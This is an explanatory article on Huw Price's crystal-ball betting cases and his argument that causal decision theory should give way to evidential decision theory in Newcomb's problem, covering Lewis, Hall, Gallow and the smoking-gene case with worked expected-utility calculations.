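# Huw Price's Crystal-Ball Cases and the Argument for Evidential Decision Theory

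## Newcomb's problem, chance and foreknowledge

Huw Price's crystal-ball cases are imaginary bets in which a person knows the chances of a coin toss and also has trustworthy news of how it will turn out. Price, then a philosopher at the University of Sydney, devised them for a debate in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. For example, a crystal ball that you have every reason to trust might show a fair coin landing tails tomorrow. The questions are how you should bet and whether your answer commits you to anything in Newcomb's problem, an older puzzle about a reliable predictor and two boxes of money.

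In *Causation, Chance and the Rational Significance of Supernatural Evidence* (2011 preprint; published in *The Philosophical Review* 121:4, 2012), Price argued that anyone who trusts the crystal ball over the coin's known chances should also take just one box in the strong form of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor would be right even about a random choice. In *“Click!” Bait for Causalists* (2018), Price and Liu developed this idea into a dilemma for causal decision theory, the view that you should choose the act you expect to bring about the best outcome. If its defenders explain causation through its role in rational choice, their theory either agrees with its main rival, evidential decision theory, or gives way to it. If they explain causation some other way, it remains a mystery why causation should govern choice at all.

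### The two boxes

The problem is named after William Newcomb, an American theoretical physicist (New Statesman, 2025), and Robert Nozick introduced it to philosophers in 1969. In Price's version, God offers you whatever is in an opaque box and says you may also take the $1,000 in a transparent box beside it. Satan chose the opaque box's contents, putting in $1,000,000 if he predicted that you would leave the $1,000 and nothing if he predicted that you would take it. His predictions are right about 99% of the time. Taking only the opaque box is called one-boxing, and taking both is called two-boxing.

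The table gives the payoffs. The figure in brackets is the probability of finding the opaque box in that state, given the choice.

| Your choice | Satan put the million in | Satan put nothing in |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxing | $1,000,000 (0.99) | $0 (0.01) |
| Two-boxing | $1,001,000 (0.01) | $1,000 (0.99) |

The argument for taking both boxes starts from the fact that Satan has already acted. The million is either in the opaque box or not, and nothing you do now seems to change that. Either way, the two boxes together hold $1,000 more than the opaque box alone. Nozick calls the principle behind this argument Dominance: if your choice doesn't affect the state of the world, and one act never does worse than another and sometimes does better, you should prefer the first. Hardly anyone would dispute this in ordinary betting. If two bets on a fair coin pay the same on heads, you take the one that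 pays more on tails.

The argument for taking one box starts from Satan's record, in which people who take one box nearly always find a million in it and people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty. To weigh this evidence, decision theorists calculate each act's expected utility, the average of its possible payoffs weighted by their probabilities. They disagree about which probabilities to use.

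Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that you should choose the act on whose supposed performance you expect the best outcome, whether or not the act causes it. Its weights are evidential probabilities, which measure how strongly you should expect an outcome O on the supposition that you perform the act A:

V(A) = Σⱼ V(Oⱼ) × P_evidential(Oⱼ | A)

Here V(Oⱼ) is the value of an outcome, for present purposes its worth in dollars. With Price's numbers:

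V(one box) = $0 × 0.01 + $1,000,000 × 0.99 = $990,000

V(both boxes) = $1,000 × 0.99 + $1,001,000 × 0.01 = $11,000

One-boxing has the higher evidential expected value, by $979,000. It would still come out ahead if Satan were a far worse predictor. If he is equally accurate about one-boxers and two-boxers, his accuracy need only exceed 50.05%. Bourne and Caddick Bourne (2024), in *The Absurdity of Rational Choice*, accordingly treat the very high success rate in the usual story as a way of dramatising the problem, which only requires a predictor reliable enough to give one-boxing the higher evidential expected value.

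Causal decision theory (CDT) has a formula of the same shape, with causal probabilities as its weights:

U(A) = Σⱼ V(Oⱼ) × P_causal(Oⱼ | A)

The causal probability of an outcome differs from one act to another only if the outcome causally depends on what you do. What Satan put in the box does not, on the usual understanding, depend on your choice. So the causal probability that the opaque box is empty is one and the same number, α, for both acts:

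U(one box) = $0 × α + $1,000,000 × (1 − α)

U(both boxes) = $1,000 × α + $1,001,000 × (1 − α) = U(one box) + $1,000

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one, whatever the value of α. If you are nearly sure that the million is there (α = 0.01), one box is worth $990,000 and both are worth $991,000. If you are nearly sure that it is not (α = 0.99), the figures are $10,000 and $11,000. A defender of CDT (a Causalist) takes both boxes in every case, while a defender of EDT (an Evidentialist) takes one.

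David Lewis, the American philosopher whose views Price examines most closely, wrote CDT in a slightly different form. Lewis began with a list of "dependency hypotheses", K₁, K₂ and so on, each of which specifies how the things you care about depend on what you do. In Newcomb's problem two will suffice: the opaque box is empty, or it is full. Then

U(A) = Σᵢ P(Kᵢ) × V(A & Kᵢ)

The weights P(Kᵢ) are your credences in the hypotheses, or degrees of belief on a scale from 0 to 1. They must be unconditional, meaning that you hold them without supposing you have made either choice. Lewis insisted on this because credences conditional on the act, P(Kᵢ | A), would include the evidence your choice gives about the box, and the formula would then give the same answer as EDT.

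### The argument from riches

Causalists, who take both boxes, know that over many plays they will average $11,000 while one-boxers average $990,000. One-boxers think this supports their choice. The title of Lewis's *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) comes from their taunt: if two-boxers are so smart, why aren't they rich? The philosopher Arif Ahmed made the same point in a line quoted by the New Statesman, saying "I'll take the money every time" if he must choose between being rational and being rich.

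Lewis replied that two-boxers never had any choice about a million. Their opaque boxes were already empty when they chose, so taking only the opaque box would have left them with nothing. The riches "were reserved for the irrational", though Lewis preferred to say that irrationality had been "pre-rewarded", in case anyone thought that the irrational choice caused the reward. James Joyce, another Causalist, whom Price quotes, applied the same point to the winners. A one-boxer holding a million must admit that she would have had it whatever she did. Taking both boxes would have given her $1,001,000, so her choice cost her $1,000.

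This standard reply depends on a counterfactual conditional, a claim about what would have happened if the player had chosen otherwise. One-boxers instead use indicative conditionals, such as "If I take one box, I will be a millionaire." On the usual reading, both kinds of conditional are true of the same person in the same game, which partly explains why neither side can persuade the other.

Without claiming to have won the exchange, Lewis asked whether Evidentialists must at least accept his moral, that a good enough predictor can arrange for rational people to end up poor and irrational people rich. To find out, he imagined that the predictor changes sides and now leaves a million if and only if he foresees the choice that is irrational according to EDT. This story contradicts itself however EDT ranks the choices. If one-boxing is irrational according to EDT, then it is a sign of the million,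 so anyone who knows the predictor's policy should, by EDT, take one box. The same reversal follows if two-boxing is irrational. If EDT ranks the two choices equal, the predictor never leaves a million, so both boxes are worth $1,000 more than one and the choices are not equal.

An Evidentialist therefore cannot foresee, when she chooses, that the act she considers rational will leave her poorer. She can still take the million as a sign that she chose rationally, while a Causalist can still see it as a reward for irrationality. Lewis called this a standoff. The argument from riches has some force for an outsider, since the aim of the game is to get rich, but it will not persuade anyone who thinks the fair comparison is with what the same person would have got from the same boxes by choosing differently.

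### Chance and inadmissible evidence

To get past the standoff, Price looked for a case in which Causalists themselves side with the evidence, and he found one in Lewis's work on chance. Chance is the objective probability of an event, such as one half for heads on a fair coin, whereas credence is a person's degree of belief that the event will happen. Under Lewis's Principal Principle, your credence in an event should equal what you take its chance to be.

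Lewis (1980), in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, applied the rule to a coin that seems biased towards heads. Its centre of mass is off to one side, it has landed heads in 86 of 100 earlier tosses, and duplicates of it have landed heads about 90% of the time over thousands of tosses. You nevertheless remain quite sure, for whatever reason, that the chance of heads on this toss is 50%. Lewis concluded that your degree of belief that it will land heads should still be 50%. The coin's shape and history bear on the toss only through the chance of heads, and you are already sure what that chance is.

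Cian Dorr's seminar notes, *Lewis on chance*, set out the ingredients of Lewis's first formal version. Let A be any proposition, let X be the proposition that the chance of A at a certain time is x, and let E be any further evidence that is admissible at that time. Let C be a reasonable initial credence function, meaning a set of credences that a rational person could start from before gathering any evidence. Then

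C(A | X & E) = x

The meaning of "admissible" is crucial here. Evidence is inadmissible if it bears on the outcome of a chance event other than through the event's chance. Christopher Meacham's *Three Proposals Regarding a Theory of Chance* illustrates this with a crystal ball. If a reliable ball shows that a fair coin will land heads, your credence in heads should be near 1, not 0.5. A ticket that pays $10 on heads would then be worth almost $10 to you, although someone who knew only the chances should pay no more than $5 for it.

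Lewis gave an example without a crystal ball. In it, you know that a coin is fair and that it will fall heads in 99 of the next 100 tosses. These facts are consistent, because a fair coin has a tiny but nonzero chance, roughly 8 in 10²⁹, of giving exactly 99 heads in 100 tosses. If you are asked about one of those tosses and have no way to tell it from the others, your credence in heads should be 0.99. Lewis wrote that it would be an "obvious blunder" to apply the Principal Principle and say one half. The tally of the next hundred tosses includes the toss you are asking about, unlike the 86 earlier heads in the suspicious coin example, which were results of other tosses.

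Lewis's treatment of chance thus implies that if the crystal ball shows tails, and the stakes are the same on both sides, one should bet on tails. Wolfgang Schwarz has suggested on his blog that an oracle who foretells heads reveals a high chance of heads, and Ned Hall has defended a view of chance on which no evidence is inadmissible. Both disagree with Lewis about what the chances are, but this makes no difference to the bet.

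Price noticed a contrast between this view and Lewis's two-boxing. Lewis let evidence override chance in the coin case but refused to let it override causation in Newcomb's problem. These verdicts are consistent as they stand, since a Causalist may hold that a credence should depend on all the evidence while the value of an act should depend only on what the act causes. Price therefore uses betting games in which the same person faces both questions at once.

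### News from the future

A crystal ball is one source of foreknowledge, which is knowledge of a future event that the event itself causes. Lewis also had other sources in mind, which Hall, in a 1994 paper that Price quotes, lists as "time travellers, seers, and circular spacetimes". In a circular spacetime, a path into the future leads back into the past. Hall calls anything that carries information back from the future a crystal ball, whether or not it is "magical quartz". The cases do not require that any crystal ball exist, only that a person have reasonable grounds for believing in one. They are therefore unaffected if time travel is highly implausible, as Price (2026) thinks it reasonable to conclude in *Lewis and the Price of Time Travel*.

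Time travel is one possible source of inadmissible evidence. A visitor from next week who had read the result of tomorrow's toss would serve as well as a crystal ball. Her report today would be an effect of tomorrow's toss, and so a case of backward causation, in which the effect comes before its cause. The *Introduction to the Special Issue* (2026) on Lewis's work on time travel points out that travel to the past always requires backward causation. It does not follow from the toss's influence on the report that your bet has any influence on the toss.

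The informant in the games in Price's 2011 text is Satan, not a time traveller. Bourne and Caddick Bourne, who work from the journal version, also describe the source of the news as supernatural, but add that it could equally be the testimony of time travellers. The time-travel versions of Newcomb's problem that they discuss come from a 2020 book by Nikk Effingham. In one, which Effingham credits to Daniel Nolan, you travel back to an archaeological dig where everyone keeps what they unearth. You badly want a certain statue. A newspaper from the future, probably accurate, reports that a person with one thumb found it. Everyone else at the dig appears to have both thumbs, and you must decide whether to cut off one of yours with the hedge clippers you have.

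Effingham thinks you should cut off your thumb if you value the statue more than your thumb. He argues that finding the statue causally depends on the cutting, so CDT and EDT give the same advice. Bourne and Caddick Bourne object that a world in which you lose your thumb and some other one-thumbed person finds the statue is no more remote than one in which you find it. Effingham claims only that time travel alters what a Causalist should do, whereas Price holds that news from the future exposes a fault in CDT as Causalists usually understand it.

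Lewis was wary of such cases. In his 1981 paper on CDT he set aside agents who think they may have foreknowledge of chance events, and described their situation as "much more problematic for decision theory than the Newcomb problems". A year later he gave an example in a letter to the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz. Price (2009) reproduced their correspondence in *The Lion, the 'Which?' and the Wardrobe*. In the example, you are about to go into battle. Spending all you have on armour would greatly improve your chances of survival, but you would be a pauper afterwards. You learn from news from the future, which you have excellent reason to trust, that you will survive, but not whether you bought the armour. Should you buy it?

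Lewis wrote "I have no idea", and he saw excellent reasons on both sides. Effingham, who puts the chance of survival at 0.99 with the armour and 0.5 without it, says the knight should keep his money. The decision is harder than the bet on the coin because the armour changes the chance of survival, whereas the bet does not change the coin's chances. A knight who goes without armour has good evidence that he will live, but he has turned down the only thing in his power that would make his death less likely.

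## Price's betting games with a crystal ball

Price's games are simpler than Lewis's battle. You bet on a fair coin, and nothing you do alters the chance of heads. Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence and his version of CDT both bear on this one decision.

### A free bet on a fair coin

God offers you a bet on one toss of a fair coin. A correct bet on heads pays $100, a correct bet on tails pays $50, and a wrong bet costs nothing. Satan then confirms that the coin is fair, but adds that on the future occasions when you bet on it, it lands tails about 99% of the time. On other occasions it lands tails about half the time.

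Price calls this the chancy Newcomb problem, or Chewcomb for short. Satan is truthful and serves as the crystal ball. You expect that you, or people like you, will play many times, so the 99% describes a large class of tosses. Like the 99 heads in Lewis's example, the run of tails is compatible with a fair coin, and the only odd thing is that anyone knows about it in advance.

| Your bet | Winning payoff | Worth by the chances | Worth by Satan's evidence |
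|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | $100 | $50 | $1 |
| Tails | $50 | $25 | $49.50 |

Suppose first that you must bet one way or the other, a version that Price calls Unconditional Chewcomb. Given Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence, your credence in tails should be 0.99, and you should bet on tails. His version of CDT can give the same result. It weights each dependency hypothesis by your unconditional credence in it, and since your bet has no influence on the toss, two hypotheses are enough: the coin lands heads (K_H) or it lands tails (K_T). You are certain to bet, so Satan's figures are simply your credences:

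U(bet heads) = $100 × 0.01 + $0 × 0.99 = $1

U(bet tails) = $0 × 0.01 + $50 × 0.99 = $49.50

Conditional Chewcomb adds the option of not betting, which pays nothing. The bet is free, so you gain nothing by declining it, but the option changes the status of Satan's evidence. Your credence in heads is now 0.01 if you suppose that you bet and 0.5 if you suppose that you don't, and Lewis's formula excludes credences that depend on supposing an act. According to Price, the only unconditional figures left are the chances. With a chance of 0.5 for each outcome, a bet on heads is worth $50 and a bet on tails $25, so Lewis's theory favours heads.

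### The trilemma for Lewis

Lewis therefore has three ways to answer, and Price attaches a cost to each.

| When you must bet | When you may decline | Cost to Lewis |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | Heads | He ignores inadmissible evidence, against his own view of chance |
| Tails | Tails | He lets in credences conditional on an act, against his own version of CDT |
| Tails | Heads | His advice changes because of an option that nobody has reason to take |

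The formula seems to produce the mixed answer, which is hard to defend. Arif Ahmed pointed out to Price that this answer violates Independence, the principle that adding an option should not reverse your preference between two existing ones. It also makes the right bet depend on how the organisers run the game, so that you should back tails if you choose whether to bet before choosing a side, but heads if you make both choices at once.

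A more careful statement of Lewis's theory doesn't remove the difficulty. For decisions that involve chance, Lewis took the dependency hypotheses to be conditionals about chances, such as "If I were to bet on tails, the chance of heads would be one half." Here the chance is one half whatever you do, so the only hypothesis is that the coin is fair. The utility of betting on tails is then the value of betting on tails with a fair coin. But that value is itself an average over heads and tails, so it depends on which probabilities you use. The chances favor betting on heads, while Satan's figures favor betting on tails. Using Satan's figures in Conditional Chewcomb, however, makes an act's utility depend on what the act is evidence for, which Lewis designed CDT to leave out.

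Lewis knew that such cases were awkward. In his 1981 paper, he set aside agents with foreknowledge while comparing his theory with several earlier ones. One of these was by the philosopher Jordan Howard Sobel, whose own reservations concerned only such agents. Lewis added that he had "no firm views" about these cases. In his 1982 letter to Rabinowicz, he wondered whether the distinction between rational and irrational conduct might presuppose something that fails in them.

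Price finds this unsatisfactory by Lewis's own standards. Lewis's view of inadmissible evidence gives a clear answer when you must bet, and it is implausible that the answer changes when you may decline. CDT then "escapes defeat only by withdrawing from the field". Newcomb's problem is extraordinary too, and if a Causalist may decline to apply the theory to one strange case, it is unclear why anyone should trust it in the other. The complaint is fair against Lewis, but it has less force against a Causalist who can say what to do in the games.

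### Holding the result fixed

Gallow gives such a reply in *Decision and Foreknowledge* (*Noûs*), arguing that foreknowledge creates no new problems for CDT. In one case, you can pay $50 for a bet that pays $150 if a fair coin lands heads, so you would gain $100 or lose $50. Before you decide, an oracle you trust tells you the coin will land tails. If CDT evaluates the bet by the chances, the bet is worth ½ × $100 − ½ × $50 = $25, so by CDT you should accept a bet you know you will lose.

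Gallow agrees that this would be terrible advice. Jack Spencer, who raised the problem, avoids it by denying that the chance of heads is still one half once you have the foreknowledge. Gallow keeps the chance at one half and instead changes the account of what would happen if you bet, drawing on an observation by the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. Suppose you refuse a bet on heads, and the coin lands heads. "If you had taken the bet, you would have won" seems certainly true, although the chance of winning was only one half when you refused. When we imagine that you had bet, we keep the actual result of the toss as well as its chance.

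Gallow turns this into a rule called Causal Independence. If your choice has no causal influence on whether something happens, then choosing differently would not change whether it happens. You are sure that the coin will land tails, and its result does not depend on your bet, so betting would lose you $50. By CDT, the bet is therefore worth −$50 and you should refuse it.

Rabinowicz (2009) offered an earlier, partial solution in *Letters from Long Ago*, arguing that CDT should use "centred" chances, which depend partly on what happens after the choice. If an act turns out badly because of an event that was very unlikely, the centred chance of that event given the act is one, since it did occur. Gallow accepts a related requirement, Strong Centering: if you perform an act, then what would happen if you performed it is what does happen. On its own, this requirement settles the result only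 for the act you actually perform. If you refuse the bet, the toss that would have followed had you accepted is still treated as having even odds. With credence c that you will bet, betting is then worth 25 − 75c dollars, so you should refuse when c is above one third and accept when it is below. This is still bad advice, because someone who has refused knows just as well as before that the coin will land tails.

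Gallow defends CDT with an added rule that neither Lewis nor Rabinowicz had explicitly discussed. The defence does not work for Lewis's own version, in which the chances effectively determine what would happen.

The rule also gives an answer in Conditional Chewcomb. Let b be your credence that you will bet. Your unconditional credence in heads combines the two conditional ones:

P(heads) = 0.01 × b + 0.5 × (1 − b) = 0.5 − 0.49b

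Since the coin's result does not depend on your choice, CDT can use this figure for every option:

U(bet heads) = 100 × (0.5 − 0.49b) = 50 − 49b

U(bet tails) = 50 × (0.5 + 0.49b) = 25 + 24.5b

The two bets are worth the same when b is 25/73.5, or about 0.34, and tails is better above that. Not betting is worth nothing, and each bet is worth more than nothing at every value of b, so a player who thinks this through should expect to bet. As b approaches 1, the value of heads falls to $1 and the value of tails rises to $49.50, the same figures as when she must bet. Even a player who starts out sure that she will decline, and so values heads at $50, will switch from heads to tails as she becomes more inclined to bet.

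A Causalist can therefore bet on tails in both games without using credences conditional on an act as weights, because Satan's evidence does not distinguish the two bets. A bet on heads is just as strong a sign of tails as a bet on tails is, so the preference for tails is not an attempt to produce good news.

Price could object to using b, since he holds that a person has no credences about an act while she is deliberating over it. But without b, her unconditional credence in heads is undefined, not one half, which would be right only if she were certain not to bet. The objection might mean that CDT makes no recommendation in Conditional Chewcomb, but it would not mean that CDT recommends heads.

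### A million on the toss

The third game, which Price calls Boxy Chewcomb, is closer to the original puzzle. God offers you the contents of an opaque box, which you will collect tomorrow. It will contain $1,000,000 if a fair coin tossed at midnight lands tails, and nothing if it lands heads. You may also take $1,000 from a transparent box. Satan whispers that, according to his crystal ball, the coin lands tails in 99% of future cases where people take only the opaque box, and heads in 99% of those where they take both.

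The payoffs and evidential probabilities are the same as in Newcomb's problem, so the evidential values are again $990,000 for one box and $11,000 for both. Unlike in Newcomb's problem, nobody has yet settled what the opaque box will contain. On the ordinary view of causation, this makes no difference to CDT, because your choice of boxes has no more influence on a fair coin than on a prediction made yesterday.

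Causal Independence leads to two-boxing here. Let q be your credence that you will take one box. Your credence in tails is then 0.99q + 0.01(1 − q), or 0.01 + 0.98q, and

U(one box) = 10,000 + 980,000q

U(both boxes) = 11,000 + 980,000q

Taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more than taking one at every value of q. The more confident you are that you will take one box, the more money you expect to find in it, which raises the value of both options equally. In the coin bets, a higher credence in tails raised the value of one bet and lowered the value of the other.

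Price saw that Boxy Chewcomb, unlike the coin bets, has no version in which Satan's evidence is unconditional, because the evidence concerns the very choice you have to make. A Causalist can also tell a one-boxer who wins the million that she would have had $1,000 more if she had taken both boxes. But a player who bets on tails and wins $50 would have won nothing by betting on heads. Price therefore allowed that a Causalist might follow the evidence in the coin bets and still take both boxes in Boxy Chewcomb. He added that she would need a version of CDT that permits following the evidence in the coin bets without requiring it in Boxy Chewcomb.

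Gallow's rule supplies it, so the first two games do not establish one-boxing on their own. They show that a Causalist must let foreknowledge affect her credences about things her choice does not influence, and she can do that while taking both boxes. To establish one-boxing, Price has to challenge the claim that the one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer by taking both boxes, and he does so with a new account of causation.

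A case in Gallow's paper, based on one by John Roberts, has the same structure as Boxy Chewcomb with lower stakes. On Christmas Eve there are two presents under the tree, one for you and one for your sister. One contains a toy and the other a lump of coal. You have a sticker to put on either present, and the oracle tells you that the present you choose will be the one with the toy. Roberts and the Evidentialist think you should put the sticker on your own present, as does Christopher Hitchcock, whose decision theory departs from standard CDT in cases of foreknowledge. Gallow thinks it makes no difference where you put it, because the sticker does not affect which present contains the toy.

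Gallow admits that the opposite view is intuitive but attributes this to an illusion of control. Suppose your sister has the sticker and must pay $90 to put it on her own present, while you can see inside both presents. Whichever present holds the toy, you will think she is wasting her money. The example explains the Causalist's position well, but it is unlikely to persuade an Evidentialist, who will reply that your sister has to choose based on her evidence, not yours.

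### The pauper's armour

The coin bets may suggest that everyone agrees about foreknowledge as long as the boxes stay out of it. Lewis's battle shows otherwise. In Gallow's version, the pauper's problem, you have a 90% chance of surviving tomorrow's battle if you spend your life savings on armour and a 10% chance if you don't. The oracle tells you that you will survive. Gallow assumes that you value your life ten times as much as your savings:

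| Your choice | You survive | You die |
|---|---|---|
| Buy the armour | 10 | 0 |
| Keep your savings | 11 | 1 |

Without the oracle, the armour is worth buying because the expected utility is 9 with it and 2 without it. Once you know you will survive, EDT favours keeping your savings, by 11 to 10, because you expect to live either way.

CDT gives a less definite answer. Causal Independence does not apply to your survival, which does depend on the armour, so a Causalist cannot treat it as settled whatever she does. Gallow relies on Strong Centering instead. If you are going to buy the armour, then buying it gives you 10, while keeping your savings would have given you a 90% chance of death and an expected utility of 2. If you are going to keep your savings, then keeping them gives you 11, while buying would have given you 9. With credence b that you will buy,

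U(buy) = 10b + 9(1 − b) = 9 + b

U(keep savings) = 2b + 11(1 − b) = 11 − 9b

The two are equal when b is 1/5, so you should buy the armour if you think you are more than 20% likely to buy it, and keep your savings if you think it less likely. In practice the oracle's news favours buying, because survivors mostly wear armour and the news therefore raises your credence that you will buy. If you thought the two choices equally likely beforehand, that credence should rise to 90%. It would stay below 20% only if it had started below about 2.7%.

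Gallow thinks it is a fault in CDT that the right choice depends on what you expect to choose, but doesn't think foreknowledge creates the fault. It also arises if a fairy godmother has left a cake in whichever of two cities she predicted you would visit. Gallow still defends what CDT implies about the value of the armour. A friend who buys it and survives has probably saved her own life, and a friend who survives without it has kept her savings and lost nothing, so each has reason to be content with her choice. Other versions of CDT give a firm verdict one way or the other, but Gallow objects that they violate either Causal Independence or Strong Centering and so go wrong in other bets.

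Ahmed has used a similar case against the Causalists. As Schwarz presents it in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, you can spend your money on armour or on drink, and a time traveller tells you whether you will survive. Ahmed thinks you clearly shouldn't buy the armour whatever she reports. If you will die, you may as well enjoy the drink, and if you will live, you don't need protection. Yet before she speaks, you should obviously buy it. If this is right, the case is a counterexample to the principle that you should prefer an act if you would prefer it on every possible answer to some question. Causalists use that principle to defend two-boxing, since a friend who could see into the opaque box would advise you to take both boxes whatever she saw.

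Schwarz does not share the intuition and expects people to divide over it as they do over Newcomb's problem. Suppose the traveller says that you will die. If you then decide not to buy the armour, you should think it likely that the armour would have stopped the blow that kills you, which is a reason to buy it. With Gallow's utilities, CDT favours buying if your credence that you will buy is below 0.8 and not buying if it is above, so neither decision is stable. If the traveller says that you will live, Schwarz thinks that either choice could be rational for someone who doesn't mind being injured, and leans towards not buying the armour.

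The numbers also raise some difficulty for Ahmed's side. Suppose a thousand paupers each hear a true report before choosing, and the chances of survival stay as they were. If they all follow EDT, none of them buys armour and about 100 survive. If they all buy it whatever they hear, about 900 survive. An Evidentialist can answer that, among paupers who hear the same report, those who keep their savings always do better. That is correct, but it leaves out how the two policies compare overall, which is the kind of comparison one-boxers appeal to when they ask why two-boxers aren't rich.

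## Price's account of causation and what it recommends

Price wants to deny that a winning one-boxer would have been $1,000 richer if she had taken both boxes. To do so, he needs an account of causation on which the contents of the opaque box depend on her choice. He models this account on Ned Hall's account of chance.

### Chance as an expert

Hall explains why chance should guide credence by comparing chance to an expert. Some experts know a great deal, while others, whom Hall calls analyst-experts, are extremely good at judging how evidence bears on a claim. Hall treats chance as an analyst-expert, so your credence in an event should match its chance conditional on all your evidence. Suppose a trustworthy crystal ball shows a coin landing tails. Lewis holds that the chance of tails is still one half and that the case is an exception to the Principal Principle. Hall holds that the chance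 of tails given the ball's report is close to one, so the chances are odd but the principle needs no exception.

Price points out that conditional chances do not achieve this on their own, because someone could insist that a fair coin has a chance of one half no matter what Satan whispers. Hall rules out that view by definition, since a value that reflected the evidence so badly would not be chance.

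Price then applies Hall's view to Boxy Chewcomb, where a midnight coin toss decides whether the opaque box will hold the million. Given Satan's report, the chance of tails is 0.99 if you take one box and 0.01 if you take both. You decide which to do, so one-boxing raises the chance of tails from 0.01 to 0.99. If causing something involves raising its chance, one-boxing causes tails. The usual argument that you cannot influence the coin depends on the chance being one half either way, which Hall denies.

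The doubtful step is the one from conditional chance to influence. A storm is more likely given that the barometer has fallen, but you cannot bring on a storm by pushing the needle down. A high conditional chance gives you influence only if the connection would survive your choosing the condition yourself. Price's definition, which he calls EviCausalism, takes this into account. Leaving aside outcomes that the agent does not care about, it amounts to this:

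On Price's account, an outcome B causally depends on an act A if and only if an expert in your position, when calculating the evidential expected value of A, would assign B a different probability on the supposition that you do A. In symbols, P(B | A) ≠ P(B).

Someone deciding whether to push the needle should not count the push as evidence of a storm, so the storm does not depend on it. In Newcomb's problem, if your choice really is evidence for you about what is in the box, then the contents depend on the choice, even though Satan filled the box yesterday. Nozick had already discussed versions with backward causation, and Causalists agree that one should take one box in those. Price adds that the problem must involve backward causation whenever the choice is genuine evidence. A one-boxer with a million can then say that if she had taken both boxes, she would have had only $1,000.

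Price accepts that causes existed long before there were agents, and compares this to Lewis's view that there were chances before any creature had credences. He claims that information about causes is information, in a convenient form, about how an agent should weigh her acts as evidence. It is quicker to learn that the thing in the bushes is very dangerous than to work this out from its size, hunger and claws.

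### Two ways of speaking

Price does not insist on using the word "causation" in this way. Causes normally come before their effects, and bringing about a cause is normally a good way to get its effect, but these two ordinary criteria for causation conflict in Newcomb's problem. He thinks we can keep either one, just as Lewis and Hall kept different parts of the ordinary idea of chance.

| | Keep the usual concept and allow exceptions | Revise the concept and allow none |
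|---|---|---|
| Chance | Lewis: the chance of tails is one half, but bet on tails | Hall: the chance of tails is high, so bet on tails |
| Causation | The choice does not cause the million, but take one box | The choice causes the million, so take one box |

Michael Dummett took the first option for causation in 1954. He thought a person could have reason to act for the sake of a past event, but called the connection "quasi-causation". Terence Horgan likewise recommended acting as if your choice could influence the prediction, without claiming it does.

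Price rejects the orthodox case for two-boxing, which keeps the usual concept of causation and insists that CDT has no exceptions. He compares it to an imaginary gambler who bets on heads whatever the crystal ball shows, because tails offers only an equal chance of a smaller prize. When the others get rich, this gambler says that the rewards were reserved for the irrational.

The comparison is unfair to a Causalist like Gallow, who adjusts her credence about the coin in light of the crystal ball and bets on tails. She disagrees with Price only about whether an act's being good news is a reason to perform it. Price can still ask her why causation, as she understands it, should guide choice. Price and Liu later developed this challenge into their dilemma.

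### The smoking gene

EviCausalism seems to fail in a more ordinary case. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a gene causes both cancer and a tendency to smoke. Smokers get cancer more often than other people, so EDT seems to advise someone who enjoys smoking to give it up. If causation follows the evidence, she could cause herself to lack the gene by abstaining. Price says that this would "add idiocy to irrationality". He replies that her choice is not evidence about the gene from her own point of view, and that if she thinks it is, she has made a mistake about probability.

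The "tickle defence", which several philosophers put forward around 1980, partly supports this. The gene can influence a rational choice only through the agent's beliefs and desires, for example by giving her an urge to smoke. Suppose that 60% of people with the urge have the gene, compared with 10% of those without the urge. Smoking is then a sign of the gene in the general population, because most smokers have the urge. But someone who knows she has the urge should put the probability that she has the gene at 60% whether or not she smokes.

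Lewis granted that this argument works for a fully rational agent who knows her own mind, but thought that decision theory should also advise people who are less rational. Price's reply draws on Paul Horwich's point that we can criticise an act either for being wrong given the agent's beliefs, or for being right only given beliefs she should not have had. On this view, a smoker who gives up because she has misread her own evidence needs to correct her beliefs rather than adopt another decision theory.

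Price prefers a more general argument that does not require identifying an urge in each case. Its slogan, "deliberation crowds out prediction", comes from Rabinowicz, who rejects the view. Suppose you believe that everyone with the gene smokes, and a test shows that you have it. You could infer that you will smoke, but you are still making up your mind and can decide not to. Dummett used this kind of reasoning to argue that you can coherently believe that you affect a past event only if you cannot find out before you act whether it happened. Price concludes that a deliberating agent cannot treat her act as correlated with anything she might know before she decides.

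The philosopher Jenann Ismael, whom Price quotes, tries to explain this authority by comparing decisions to promises. A promise makes itself true, so the person making it does not need evidence that she is promising. The argument is most convincing against a perfect correlation, because a single refusal would break the correlation. It is less convincing against a person's knowledge that she gives in to temptation nine times out of ten, because one refusal would not refute that. Price has to say that she should set such knowledge aside while deciding, even if it is true.

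A similar view of choice has led others to two-boxing. In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern takes up Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour's proposal to treat a choice as an intervention, an act not caused by any other factor in the situation. Standard theories of causation then imply that the choice is uncorrelated with everything it does not cause, including the prediction. You should therefore expect to be better off by intervening to take both boxes. Price agrees that agents see their choices as uncaused, but he infers that if the choice is still correlated with the prediction, the choice causes the prediction.

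Stern adds that a deliberator must be certain of the chances of her own options, because otherwise her choice could give her evidence about what those chances are. Price, by contrast, thinks she has no credences about her own act.

### Choosing by lottery

Price imagines a fair lottery that assigns people to acts, to find out which correlations survive. If the people assigned to one act do better on average than those assigned to the alternative, a rational agent should choose that act. Causalists and Evidentialists can agree about the averages even if they disagree about what follows from them.

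In the gene case, the lottery assigns half the players to smoke and half to abstain, regardless of their genes. The gene and the cancer are therefore equally common in both groups, but the abstainers miss the pleasure of smoking. So EDT recommends smoking, as CDT does.

If a lottery assigns players in Newcomb's problem to take one box or two, whether the one-box group does better depends on how the predictor works. A seer who foresees the draw will be right about 99% of the players, so those assigned one box still do far better. Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, describes a predictor who scans players' brains for a neural property that one-boxers tend to have. When the lottery comes after the scan, the property will be equally common in both groups. If half the players have it, the one-box group averages $500,000 and the two-box group $501,000.

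Price accepts this consequence. He writes that realistic predictors "will fail dismally" with random choices, and when they do, EDT properly recommends two boxes. This concedes a lot to the Causalist. Many versions of Newcomb's problem feature a brilliant psychologist or a brain scanner, and an Evidentialist who follows Price would take both boxes in all of them. EDT favours one-boxing only if the predictor's accuracy about random choices exceeds 50.05%.

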